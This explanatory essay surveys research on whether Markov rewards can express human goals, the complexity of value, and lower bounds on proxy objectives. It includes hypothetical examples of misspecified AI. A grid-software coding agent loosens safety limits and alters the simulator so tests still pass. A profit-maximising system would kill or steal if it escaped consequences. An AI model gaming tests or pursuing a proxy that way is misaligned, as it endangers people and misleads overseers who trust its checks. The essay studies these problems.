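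In another of the 2021 examples, a robot on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Its state is its position. If it may start in any cell, "always left" can be one of the best policies only when left is one of the best moves in every cell. The same holds for up, right and down. A reward that makes all four policies best therefore makes every move a best move everywhere, so a robot that zigzags earns as much as one that goes straight.

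In both cases, whether an action is good depends on what the robot did elsewhere, but a Markov reward scores each step separately and adds up the scores.

A third example is less worrying. Alice might accept only policies that would turn left in a room the robot never enters. No reward can rank these above policies that would turn right there, because both kinds earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues don't count this against rewards, since the two kinds of policy lead to identical experiences. That seems fair, as long as the robot never enters the room.

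### A test for expressibility

Alice doesn't have to guess whether a suitable reward exists. For any policy, let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's expected return is then

$$V = \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The environment and the policy fix ρ, so the only unknowns are the rewards R. Because these appear in a weighted sum, each requirement of the task becomes a linear equation or inequality. *Linear programming*, a standard method for such systems, either finds rewards that satisfy them all or shows that none exist.

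For the lamps, let ε be the margin by which the acceptable policies must win:

$$k_1 + h_0 = k_0 + h_1$$
$$k_1 + h_1 + \varepsilon \le k_1 + h_0$$
$$k_0 + h_0 + \varepsilon \le k_1 + h_0$$

Adding the two inequalities and using the equation gives 2ε ≤ 0. The program computes the largest possible ε, which is zero, and reports that no reward can express the behaviour.

The test only has to compare the acceptable policies with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. An agent can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. If the acceptable policies beat the whole fringe, these improvements must pass through the fringe before reaching the acceptable set.

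The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the problem includes Alice's list of acceptable policies, which can be very long. Four states and three actions allow 81 policies. The tidying robot had two million states, and even with two actions in each, the number of its policies has about 600,000 digits. Whether some reward can express a goal is a separate question from how much information the goal has to contain. If Alice may use only a few reward values, such as 0 and 1, the corresponding problem for orderings of policies is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

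Abel and colleagues tested a constructed reward in a textbook grid with a goal, a fire and a robot that slips sideways 35% of the time. The usual reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Alice's set contained two very cautious policies, which move at right angles to the way forward when beside the fire and rely on slipping to make progress. A learner with the constructed reward quickly found one of them. A learner with the usual reward settled on slightly different behaviour, because +1 and −1, though they look neutral, imply a degree of caution different from Alice's.

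To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions, and ran the test on each set. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible under the looser criterion, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose. A random set of policies is also a poor stand-in for a human task, because the policies a family would accept usually share a purpose. The experiment shows that the theorem isn't confined to one contrived case, but it can't be used to estimate what fraction of useful tasks a reward would miss.

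Their Theorem 4.7 may matter more in practice. It shows that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which house Bob will work in before she writes the formula. If she has a finite list of houses, she can use the same method to search for one reward that suits them all. But a formula was attractive partly because it was supposed to keep working when the surroundings changed, such as when somebody moved the toy box into the hall.

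### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories rather than over policies. A history is everything the agent observes and does, in order. Because the outcome may depend on chance, the preferences must also cover lotteries, which give each history a probability. The first four of their five axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

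*Completeness* requires an agent to judge, for any two lotteries, that one is better or that they are equally good. The axiom allows indifference, so a family may be indifferent between arranging books by size and by colour. But somebody who can't rank a just outcome against a merciful one, and doesn't find them equally good, violates it.

*Transitivity* rules out cycles. If the family prefers a quiet evening to a tidy room, and a tidy room to an early finish, it must prefer the quiet evening to the early finish.

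*Independence* concerns mixtures of outcomes. Suppose the family prefers a tidy room to a quiet evening and must choose between two coins with the same chance of heads. On heads, the first coin gives a tidy room and the second gives a quiet evening. On tails, both give a power cut. The family must prefer the first coin, however likely heads is, because the coins differ only in what heads brings.

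*Continuity* requires a break-even point. Suppose the family ranks three outcomes from best to worst: the toys are away and the vase is whole, the toys are on the floor and the vase is whole, and the vase is broken. There must be some risk of breakage at which the family is indifferent between leaving the toys on the floor and letting the robot try to put them away. In the tidying formula, the penalty of 5 set this risk at 20%. A family that would accept no risk to the vase, however small, violates continuity.

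Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when each history h has a utility u(h) whose expected value ranks all the lotteries. But this gives one number for a whole history, and a reward function has to give a number at each step. For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let A and B be two possible futures and let t be one step that might come before either. Writing t·A for "t, then A", and ~ for indifference, the axiom is

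$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A$$

This means that putting t first multiplies the difference in value between A and B by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1, whatever A and B are. Suppose γ(t) = 1, t is a ten-minute wait, A is a concert and B is the washing-up. One fair coin gives "wait, then concert" on heads and "washing-up now" on tails. Another gives "wait, then washing-up" on heads and "concert now" on tails. Both offer an even chance of the concert and an even chance of a wait, and differ only in which activity the wait delays. The axiom requires indifference between them.

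The axiom therefore forbids an earlier step from reversing the preference between later ones. Someone who wants soup for dinner after a curry lunch, but curry after a soup lunch, violates it. So does the family that wants the hall lamp off when the kitchen lamp is on, and on when the kitchen lamp is off.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the latest step, such that

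$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The five conditions are thus necessary as well as sufficient for a Markov reward. The discount here can vary from step to step, whereas the tidying formula has a single γ. The result also assumes that one policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good.

Psychologists, notably Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have shown that people's choices often depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it rationally. This reply works for someone who would want to correct the inconsistency once it was pointed out, but it is weaker for a family that thinks the matter over and still refuses to put a price on the vase.

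### Rewarding the whole history

There is a way round the fifth axiom. If the first four hold, u exists, and the designer can define the reward for step t after history h as the change in utility that t brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising u. For the lamps, let u be 1 if the robot has been through both rooms and left exactly one lamp on, and 0 otherwise. The robot then earns nothing in the kitchen. In the hall it earns 1 if it does the opposite of what it did in the kitchen, and 0 if it does the same.

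In general this reward depends on everything that has happened so far, so computing it takes memory, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to do it. If each minute can bring any of ten combinations of observation and action, a single hour has 10⁶⁰ possible histories. A learner will almost never meet the same history twice, so it can't learn the value of each from experience. For the lamps, remembering one bit is enough, but somebody has to know which bit to remember.

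Giving the robot memory fixes only violations of the fifth axiom. A goal that violates any of the first four has no utility function over histories, so no reward of this kind can express it, however much memory the robot has.

### Fairness, caution and a way back

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look at three classes of task that people might well want, and require a reward to rank *all* policies correctly. They do so because training in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the flawed ones sensibly.

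The first class has several objectives. Suppose a robot hands out six biscuits to two children, and the parents want the child who gets fewer to get as many as possible. Three each is then better than six for either child. No weighted sum of the two children's biscuits can express this preference. If the weights are w₁ for the first child and w₂ for the second, three each beats six for the first child only if 3w₁ + 3w₂ > 6w₁, which means w₂ > w₁. Three each beats six for the second child only if w₁ > w₂, which contradicts the first condition.

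Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward produces the desired ranking, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. So if no weighted sum produces the ranking, no Markov reward can. Outside a few degenerate cases, Markov rewards also cannot express strict priorities (safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker), counting how many targets a policy meets, or maximising one quantity subject to a minimum of another.

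Bowling and colleagues trace the trouble with such limits to the independence and continuity axioms. The figures in their abstract example of broken independence also fit a family that wants as much tidying as possible while *average* noise stays within a limit. A loud evening earns one point of tidiness and is one unit over the limit, and a quiet evening earns no points and is one unit under. Being loud every evening breaks the limit, so the family prefers tossing a coin between loud and quiet, which earns half a point on average and just meets the limit. Suppose the robot then has to be quiet on half of all evenings, picked at random. Being loud on all the other evenings now just meets the limit and earns half a point on average, while the coin toss earns only a quarter. The family's preference has reversed, although both plans changed in the same way. Giving the robot a better memory wouldn't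 help, because whether a loud evening is acceptable depends on how likely the quiet alternatives were, not only on what the robot has done.

The second class is caution about risk. Skalse and Abate observe that most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble is worth $1 million on average. Economists usually model this preference with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as money increases, such as the logarithm. But Skalse and Abate show that if two reward functions rank all possible trajectories in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. A designer therefore can't make a machine cautious by replacing its reward function with one whose return is the logarithm of the original return.

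Here memory does help, because the value of another dollar depends on how many the agent already has. If the state includes the agent's wealth, the reward for each step can be the logarithm of wealth after the step minus the logarithm of wealth before it. For an agent with $10,000, the certain $900,000 is worth ln 91, or 4.51, and the gamble is worth half of ln 201, or 2.65.

Skalse and Abate call their third class *modal* tasks, meaning tasks about what is possible. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state"; an everyday version is "don't lock yourself out". A robot may step onto the balcony if the door opens from outside, but not if it latches. A reward that penalises the balcony suits a house where the door latches, but needlessly confines the robot where the door opens from outside. For any modal task in a known environment, some ordinary reward gives the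 right ranking. But no single reward does so in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. To write the right reward for a particular house, the designer has to list the places from which the robot can't get back, and so has to do much of the reasoning the robot would otherwise do.

Modal tasks are useful because they leave a margin for error. Skalse and Abate suggest that a robot trained in a simulation should avoid both dangerous states and states from which it could quickly get into danger, since the simulation may understate the risk. Empowerment is also modal, because it depends on where an agent could go. The number of squares an agent could reach from a corridor, for example, depends on where the walls are.

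Machines can still learn some of these tasks. Skalse and Abate list specialised algorithms for strict priorities, limits, risk and some modal tasks. A designer who uses one still gives the machine a formula, but the formula isn't a sum of Markov rewards.

### Hunger and thirst

Animals appear to manage several needs without adding them up into a single total. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that evolution explains why. Natural selection applied only one minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age, even though a bird flies, sees and hears as if each ability had been optimised. On this view, an organism's needs are limits to satisfy, and it has to do well enough on all of them. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that two of the axioms fail for adaptive agents. Completeness fails because evolution produces equally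 viable ways of life in different niches, with no single ranking of them. Independence fails because an animal's preferences change with its context and internal condition.

The usual reply is to include the animal's internal condition in the state. A rat that chooses water when thirsty and food when hungry is consistent if its state includes how thirsty and how hungry it is. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) models thirst this way. Its example is an imaginary honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, and whose hydration level changes as it drinks or becomes dehydrated.

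This seems to answer the point about shifting preferences. It doesn't restore completeness, since knowing how thirsty a bat and an owl are doesn't help anyone rank a bat's life against an owl's. But neither animal has to choose between those lives, so that gap matters less for a designer specifying one machine. Limits on averages remain a problem for the reply, as with the noisy robot.

Ringstrom and Schrater themselves think that designers should drop rewards altogether. They define one function, $f_g$, as the probability that an action completes the goal, and another, $f_c$, as the probability that it breaks no constraint. The agent then maximises κ, its chance of reaching the goal before it violates a constraint:

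$$\kappa(x) = \max_a \Big[ f_g f_c + (1 - f_g) f_c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\,\kappa(x') \Big]$$

Here x is the current state and P gives the probabilities of the next one. The equation has the same structure as the one in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, with $f_g f_c$ as the reward for a step and $(1 - f_g) f_c$ as its discount. So, apart from a tie-break in favour of faster policies, "succeed without breaking a limit" is still a goal that a Markov reward can express. Ringstrom and Schrater's method is easier to interpret, because it keeps separate records of when and where the agent is likely to succeed or to violate a constraint, whereas a single return blends the two. Someone checking the badger for safety can therefore read off its chance of dying of thirst.

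Moving needs into the state also makes the choice of state variables part of the specification. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that goals determine which distinctions a state should contain. To someone who only wants to get to the park, all routes there are equivalent. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café become a separate category. If a designer records the robot's position but not which lamps are on, no reward defined on that state can express the family's goal.

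### Formulas with a memory

*Linear temporal logic* is a notation for statements about how events unfold over time. It adds operators such as F, "at some point from now on", and G, "always from now on", to ordinary logic. "Deliver the mug, go to the dock afterwards, and never break anything" becomes

$$F(\text{mug delivered} \wedge F\,\text{docked}) \wedge G\,\neg\text{breakage}$$

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula is about as short as the English sentence, and it contains an order of events that no reward for the latest step alone would capture.

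A *reward machine* provides the necessary memory. It has a fixed number of memory states, moves between them as events occur, and pays a reward at each move. For the lamps, it needs three:

| Memory | Robot's action | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | leaves kitchen lamp on | kitchen on | 0 |
| start | leaves kitchen lamp off | kitchen off | 0 |
| kitchen on | leaves hall lamp off | start | 1 |
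| kitchen on | leaves hall lamp on | start | 0 |
| kitchen off | leaves hall lamp on | start | 1 |
| kitchen off | leaves hall lamp off | start | 0 |

If the robot's state includes the machine's memory as well as the room, the reward is Markov again and ordinary training methods apply. A similar machine can get the robot on the grid to keep to one direction by storing its first move and rewarding every later move that matches it.

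A machine with a fixed number of memory states can't express every task. For example, a robot that must put back exactly as many objects as it took out needs a separate memory state for every possible count. Ringstrom and Schrater also object that the rules of such a machine are static, while a bodily need like thirst keeps changing by itself. Skalse and Abate note that linear temporal logic can describe only what does happen, so it can't state that the robot must be *able* to return. Computation tree logic, a related notation, can state this with the formula "AG EF start", which means that at every point on every possible path, some continuation leads back to the start. The formula has the right meaning in every house, whether or not the balcony door latches, but the robot needs a reliable map of the house to work out what the formula implies there.

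### Rewards as notation

Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics between syntax, the form of words, and meaning. Here the reward function is the syntax, and the preference it expresses is the meaning. Goals that look different can mean much the same thing, such as "eat out less" and "cook at home more". The second is easier to plan with, because it is simpler to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid.

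The tidying formula has an exact equivalent of this kind. After its correction, it paid +1 when an object went into its place and −1 when one came out. If γ is 0.9 and the task never ends, a formula that pays 0.1 for every object in place at the end of each minute ranks all policies in the same way. For example, if the robot puts a toy away in the first minute and takes it out in the third, the corrected formula gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the other gives 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. If the toy stays in place for ever, both give 1.

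Other changes to a reward formula look just as harmless but alter its meaning. Abel and Ho describe a marathon runner who stays motivated by rewarding every improvement on the previous day's time. Unless the runner also penalises getting slower, this creates a cycle like the robot's with the toy box.

Abel and Ho also compare about a dozen notations for goals by what they can express and how easily an optimiser can use them. Markov rewards suit *dynamic programming*, which finds the best action now from the value of the states that may follow, as in the calculation for the cart on its rail. Strict priorities can express some preferences that Markov rewards can't, such as those of a family that would accept no risk to the vase for any number of toys, but Abel and Ho class them as unsuited to dynamic programming.

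## How much information must a formula for human goals contain?

A formula can express a task exactly and still be as long as the instructions it was supposed to replace, as with the reward that copies a whole policy action by action. An objective that scores whole policies instead of single steps can express even tasks that no Markov reward can. It can give 1 to every policy on a list, such as the two that leave exactly one lamp on, and 0 to all others. But the objective must then contain the list, so the designer still has to write out every acceptable policy.

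The tidying robot has two million states. If it can choose from six actions in each, a complete policy takes about 5.2 million bits, or 650 kilobytes, to write down. The tidying formula has fewer than 70 characters, which makes it about ten thousand times shorter. If it specified the whole policy, the missing information would have to come from somewhere else.

### Short in which language?

The usual measure of how far something can be shortened is *Kolmogorov complexity*, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who proposed it in 1965. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a universal computer U print x and stop:

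$$K_U(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A million repetitions of "left, right" have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. No procedure can compute complexity in general, for much the same reason that nobody can compute AIXI, but counting shows that short descriptions are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. Among policies of five million bits, for example, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, which is a tiny saving.

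A policy derived from a short formula is one of these rare exceptions. Given enough time, a program that contains the formula, the optimiser and a map of the house can print the whole policy. The map therefore supplies part of the information missing from the formula, and the optimiser computes the rest.

The measure also depends on the language. If U and V are two programming languages, then

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{UV}$$

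where $c_{UV}$ is the length of a program that lets U run anything written in V. This constant is the same for every x, so for very long strings the choice of language hardly matters. For a formula of 70 characters it can matter more than everything else put together. The tidying formula is short in a language that already has words for "in place" and "breakage". Somebody had to write or train the software that gives those words a meaning, and that software may take up gigabytes. In a language with a single symbol for "what this family wants", the ideal formula would be one symbol long.

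People rely on such a dictionary without noticing. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a chief executive who tells a very capable AI system to maximise profits. Most people given that instruction would balance it against norms such as "do not kill" and "do not steal". The system would weigh killing and stealing only by their legal consequences, and would do either if it found a way to avoid those consequences. Hibbard concludes that the instructions must state the norms explicitly. But he also thinks that no set of rules can adequately describe human values, and that machines should learn them statistically instead.

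### Yudkowsky's burning building

The argument that human goals have no short formula comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building that you can't enter. The device doesn't understand English, so you mark your mother on its scanner and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her high into the air, which meets the condition you set but kills her.

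You could forbid explosions, but she might still fall from a window and break her neck. You want her alive, unburnt and not traumatised. You would accept the death of the family dog, though you would rather avoid it. You might or might not trade her life for a convicted murderer's, and your answer might depend on whether he died trying to save her. Yudkowsky argues that as you add such judgements, the wish turns into a giant lookup table of your verdicts on every possible course of events. This objective again contains the whole policy, but as a list of outcomes instead of actions. He grants that a finite message could describe all of a person's judgements, but not that the message would be small: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

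The story makes a good case against patching a formula one disaster at a time, but it doesn't measure how long an adequate wish would be. It also somewhat overstates how much work each wish would take, because the same morality matters in a fire, a flood or a car crash, and anyone who managed to write it down could reuse it for every later wish.

Two years later, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky added that leaving out a single part of human values can ruin the result. In his best-known example, a mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might replay one highly optimised experience forever. Another mind might seek the feeling of discovery or friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or befriended anyone.

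An Alignment Forum entry, *Complexity of value*, separates the two claims. Complexity means that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, and the entry points to the philosopher William Frankena's list of the many things people seem to value for their own sake. Fragility means that losing a small part of the description spoils the whole, just as dialling nine of ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to somebody 90% similar to your friend. The two properties are independent, since a telephone number is fragile but contains only about 33 bits, while a photograph contains millions and survives the loss of quite a few. The length of a formula for human values therefore depends only on their complexity, though fragility makes errors in the formula dangerous.

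*Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, states the thesis more cautiously: "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". It adds that this goes beyond the claim that an intelligent machine won't automatically do the right thing, because if the right thing were simple to encode, building a machine to do it might not be especially hard. The word "non-meta" leaves room for a short formula that refers to human values without listing them.

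### A lower bound in bits

None of these arguments gives a figure, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives one. The paper studies objectives that score only outcomes, which it calls *consequentialist*. It calls objectives that score the actions themselves, such as "1 for following this policy", *deontological*. Consequentialist objectives matter because they can reward a machine for curing cancer even when nobody knows how to cure it.

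In the model, the intended objective r* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy r̂ without knowing what environment the machine will face. The machine then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected r̂. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits the proxy carries about the intended objective. A fixed-length message that conveys the proxy must contain at least that many bits, whether it is computer code, a written constitution or a set of human judgements.

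Marklund and colleagues compare the machine with two others that have no information about what the designer wants. One follows an uninformed policy, which is also chosen without information about the environment. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected value such a policy can reach.

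The other machine knows its environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward, such as the output of an untrained network. A superintelligent robot of this kind might change the world beyond recognition. The best it can achieve on average is the *primordial value*, $\bar V$, and the standard deviation of its results is $\bar\sigma$. Marklund and colleagues consider situations where $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are close to zero and V₀ is well above them, so an incompetent machine is much safer than a competent one with the wrong aim.

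Performance is "catastrophic" if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which can lie anywhere between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and V₀. This is broader than the everyday meaning, because if V† equals V₀, even performance slightly worse than that of the robot on the floor counts as catastrophic.

A more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps the grid as people run it now, which is the contemporary value. Suppose the proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company can patch the formula against this plan, but it can't list every such plan in advance.

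Theorem 1 says that if the machine is to reach the threshold, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)} \; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The *attainability* $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ of an outcome is the probability that a machine that knows its environment and aims for o will get it, averaged over the environments it might face. The bound uses the most attainable outcome. The second factor is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a threshold v and a baseline b, it is

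$$v \log_2 \frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}$$

The reason for the product is easiest to see when every outcome is worth either 1 or 0. Suppose all the possible outcomes are divided at random into a million sets, and the environment will allow only the outcomes in one set, but the designer can't know which. Once the machine finds out, it will choose the outcome in that set that the formula scores highest. So the highest-scoring outcome has to be good in enough of the million sets. If one outcome in a thousand is good, a random choice from a set has a 0.1% chance of being good, and raising that chance to 50% takes a few bits. The designer can't infer the values of outcomes in one set from those in the others, so the designer has to supply these bits separately for each of the million sets.

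With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, the cost per set is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.999} = 4.48 - 0.50 = 3.98 \text{ bits}$$

An attainability of one in a million multiplies this by a million, which gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Many photographs take up more space. If the designer had to supply the bits as answers to questions of the form "which of these two do you prefer?", each answer would carry at most one bit. Four million answers at ten seconds each come to about 11,000 hours, which is a lot for a family but affordable for a company. (The theorem is a lower bound, so it doesn't promise that half a megabyte would be enough.)

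Marklund and colleagues reach a very different figure for their coding agent. For this agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs, and specifying just one might take terabytes. Any particular record is unlikely to be attainable, so a contingency plan would have to list perhaps millions or billions of them. The plan would then take up "millions or billions of terabytes", which is prohibitive.

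| Baseline | Attainability | Bits per set | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4.0 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 1 in a million | 48.8 | 6.1 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in a billion | 4.0 | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 2^(−1.6 × 10¹³) | 1 in a million | 8 trillion | 1 million terabytes |

The last row shows the baseline required for the larger estimate if the threshold is still 0.5. Written as a decimal, it would have nearly five trillion zeros before the first nonzero digit. There are 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) possible two-terabyte records, so in the simple case where outcomes are worth 1 or 0, a baseline this low would mean that exactly one record is good.

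The formula should use how rare good records are, not how long they are. If one record in a thousand is good, it takes about ten bits to identify a good one, whatever its length. Marklund and colleagues interpret the divergence in the same way, as the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, but their estimate for the coding agent seems to use the number of bits needed to write one out in full.

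They could reply that good records really are that rare, because nearly every two-terabyte string is meaningless noise. But physics already rules out most of the noise. A machine with an accurate model of its environment won't try to produce a record it can't produce, so the designer needs no bits to forbid it. The information needed depends on the share of good outcomes among those the machine could bring about, and nobody knows that share for a power grid.

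### When one judgement covers many cases

Low attainability makes the bound large much more easily than a low baseline does. Suppose the grid's record contains 100 readings, each with a last binary digit that is as random as a coin toss and beyond anyone's control. Then no policy can produce any particular record with a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even with a baseline of 0.001, the bound rises to about 5 × 10³⁰ bits, more than all the world's computers could store.

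That figure is absurd, because the company doesn't care about those digits. It follows from Theorem 1's assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes. Under that assumption, even if two records differ only in one irrelevant digit, the machine can't infer anything about one from knowing that the other is good, so the designer has to judge every combination of coin tosses separately.

Real preferences aren't independent in this way. The tidying formula scored every possible evening with just three weights. If human values were a weighted sum of a thousand measurable features, with each weight given to 20 bits, then 20,000 bits would be enough to specify the value of every possible outcome. Assuming independence excludes any such formula. The assumption amounts to an extreme mathematical version of Yudkowsky's claim that values resist compression, since it leaves no pattern at all.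 The theorem's conclusion holds if values have no pattern, but the theorem doesn't prove that they have none.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly relax it in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same value but the values of different cells are still independent. The bound has the same form, but it uses the attainability of a whole cell instead of a single outcome. If the records that differ only in the 100 random digits form one cell, their probabilities add up and the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ disappears.

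They argue that this kind of generalisation is still unlikely to help enough. In an environment without chance, similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If the machine can reach either all the outcomes in a cell or none, the cell is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it, and the bound stays as large as before.

The bound depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one in a million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the cell's attainability is one in a million and the bound is 4 million bits. If their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is attainable, and the bound drops to about 6 bits. Real tasks presumably fall between these two cases. For example, "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" covers many different records, and a grid operator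 who can't reach one of them can often reach another. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, including the most important kind, in which a judgement about one cell is evidence about another.

The designer in the model also has to finish the formula before the machine learns anything about its environment. Marklund and colleagues point out that a machine that could ask questions along the way would need answers only about outcomes that turned out to be possible. In the example with the sets, it would need answers about one set instead of a million.

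### Few bits and a weak optimiser

Theorem 3 shows that even a very poor formula can do some good if the optimiser doesn't push too hard. Marklund and colleagues call it Goldilocks' Law. They start from $P_0$, an even spread over the best uninformed policies, and let the machine move away from it only as far as the proxy justifies:

$$\hat P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$$

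Here $\hat f(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward of the policy π, and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the machine ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it concentrates on the policies with the highest expected proxy reward. By the theorem, for any budget of bits, however small, some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero let the machine do better than V₀. The only condition is that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

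In the proof, the proxy is a weak copy of the intended objective plus much stronger random noise. The noise is unrelated to what the designer wants, so it cancels out on average, and the first small increase in λ shifts probability towards policies that are better under the intended objective.

Applying the same rule to the burning building shows the effect of too much pressure. Suppose that, if nobody interferes, there is a 10% chance that a rescuer carries the mother 20 metres away and a one in a million chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. Otherwise, she stays inside. Let the score be her distance in hundreds of metres, and multiply each probability by $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$ before rescaling.

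| Pressure λ | Stays inside | Rescued | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 44.5% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 98.7% |

The crude wish more than quadruples her chance of rescue at λ = 10, but almost certainly kills her at λ = 20. Yudkowsky's disaster therefore requires a powerful device as well as a bad wish. He recognised this when he described some genies as harmless because they aren't very powerful or intelligent.

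The theorem is less useful to a designer than its name suggests. It proves that a suitable λ exists, but it doesn't show how to find it or how large the improvement will be, and with very few bits the improvement may be tiny. It also assumes a proxy whose errors are random. A formula that leaves out the cat is wrong in the same direction every time, so averaging won't remove the error. Developers apply a similar restraint when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues note that this restraint also reduces the machine's useful output.

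### Do language models already contain the dictionary?

If a formula for human goals is short only in a language with the right words, a large language model might supply that language. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made this case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He separates the problem of specifying a function that evaluates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the problem of getting a machine to care about those evaluations. He thinks GPT-4 came close to solving the first, because anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good, and usually get a sensible answer. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

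According to Barnett, the leading people at MIRI had expected both problems to be hard. He cites a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and a talk in which Soares used the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected language ability like GPT-4's to arrive so early.

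In a preface added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that it would be false to say he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He points out that the story's Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and that the story is about the algorithmic complexity of the values themselves. It concerns how much information a machine's goals must contain, since a machine can predict people's judgements perfectly and still pursue something else. Soares likewise says that most of the difficulty lies in directing a powerful mind toward any chosen goal.

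The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Using a language model moves information from the instruction into the model's weights without changing the Kolmogorov complexity of human values. "Do what the user would approve of" is about 35 characters long, but a model with eight billion 16-bit weights needs 16 gigabytes to interpret it. The information still has to be there, as Yudkowsky says, but Barnett is right that nobody has to write it out by hand, which used to look like a large part of the problem. He thinks the complexity of value shows only that machines must learn values instead of having them programmed in.

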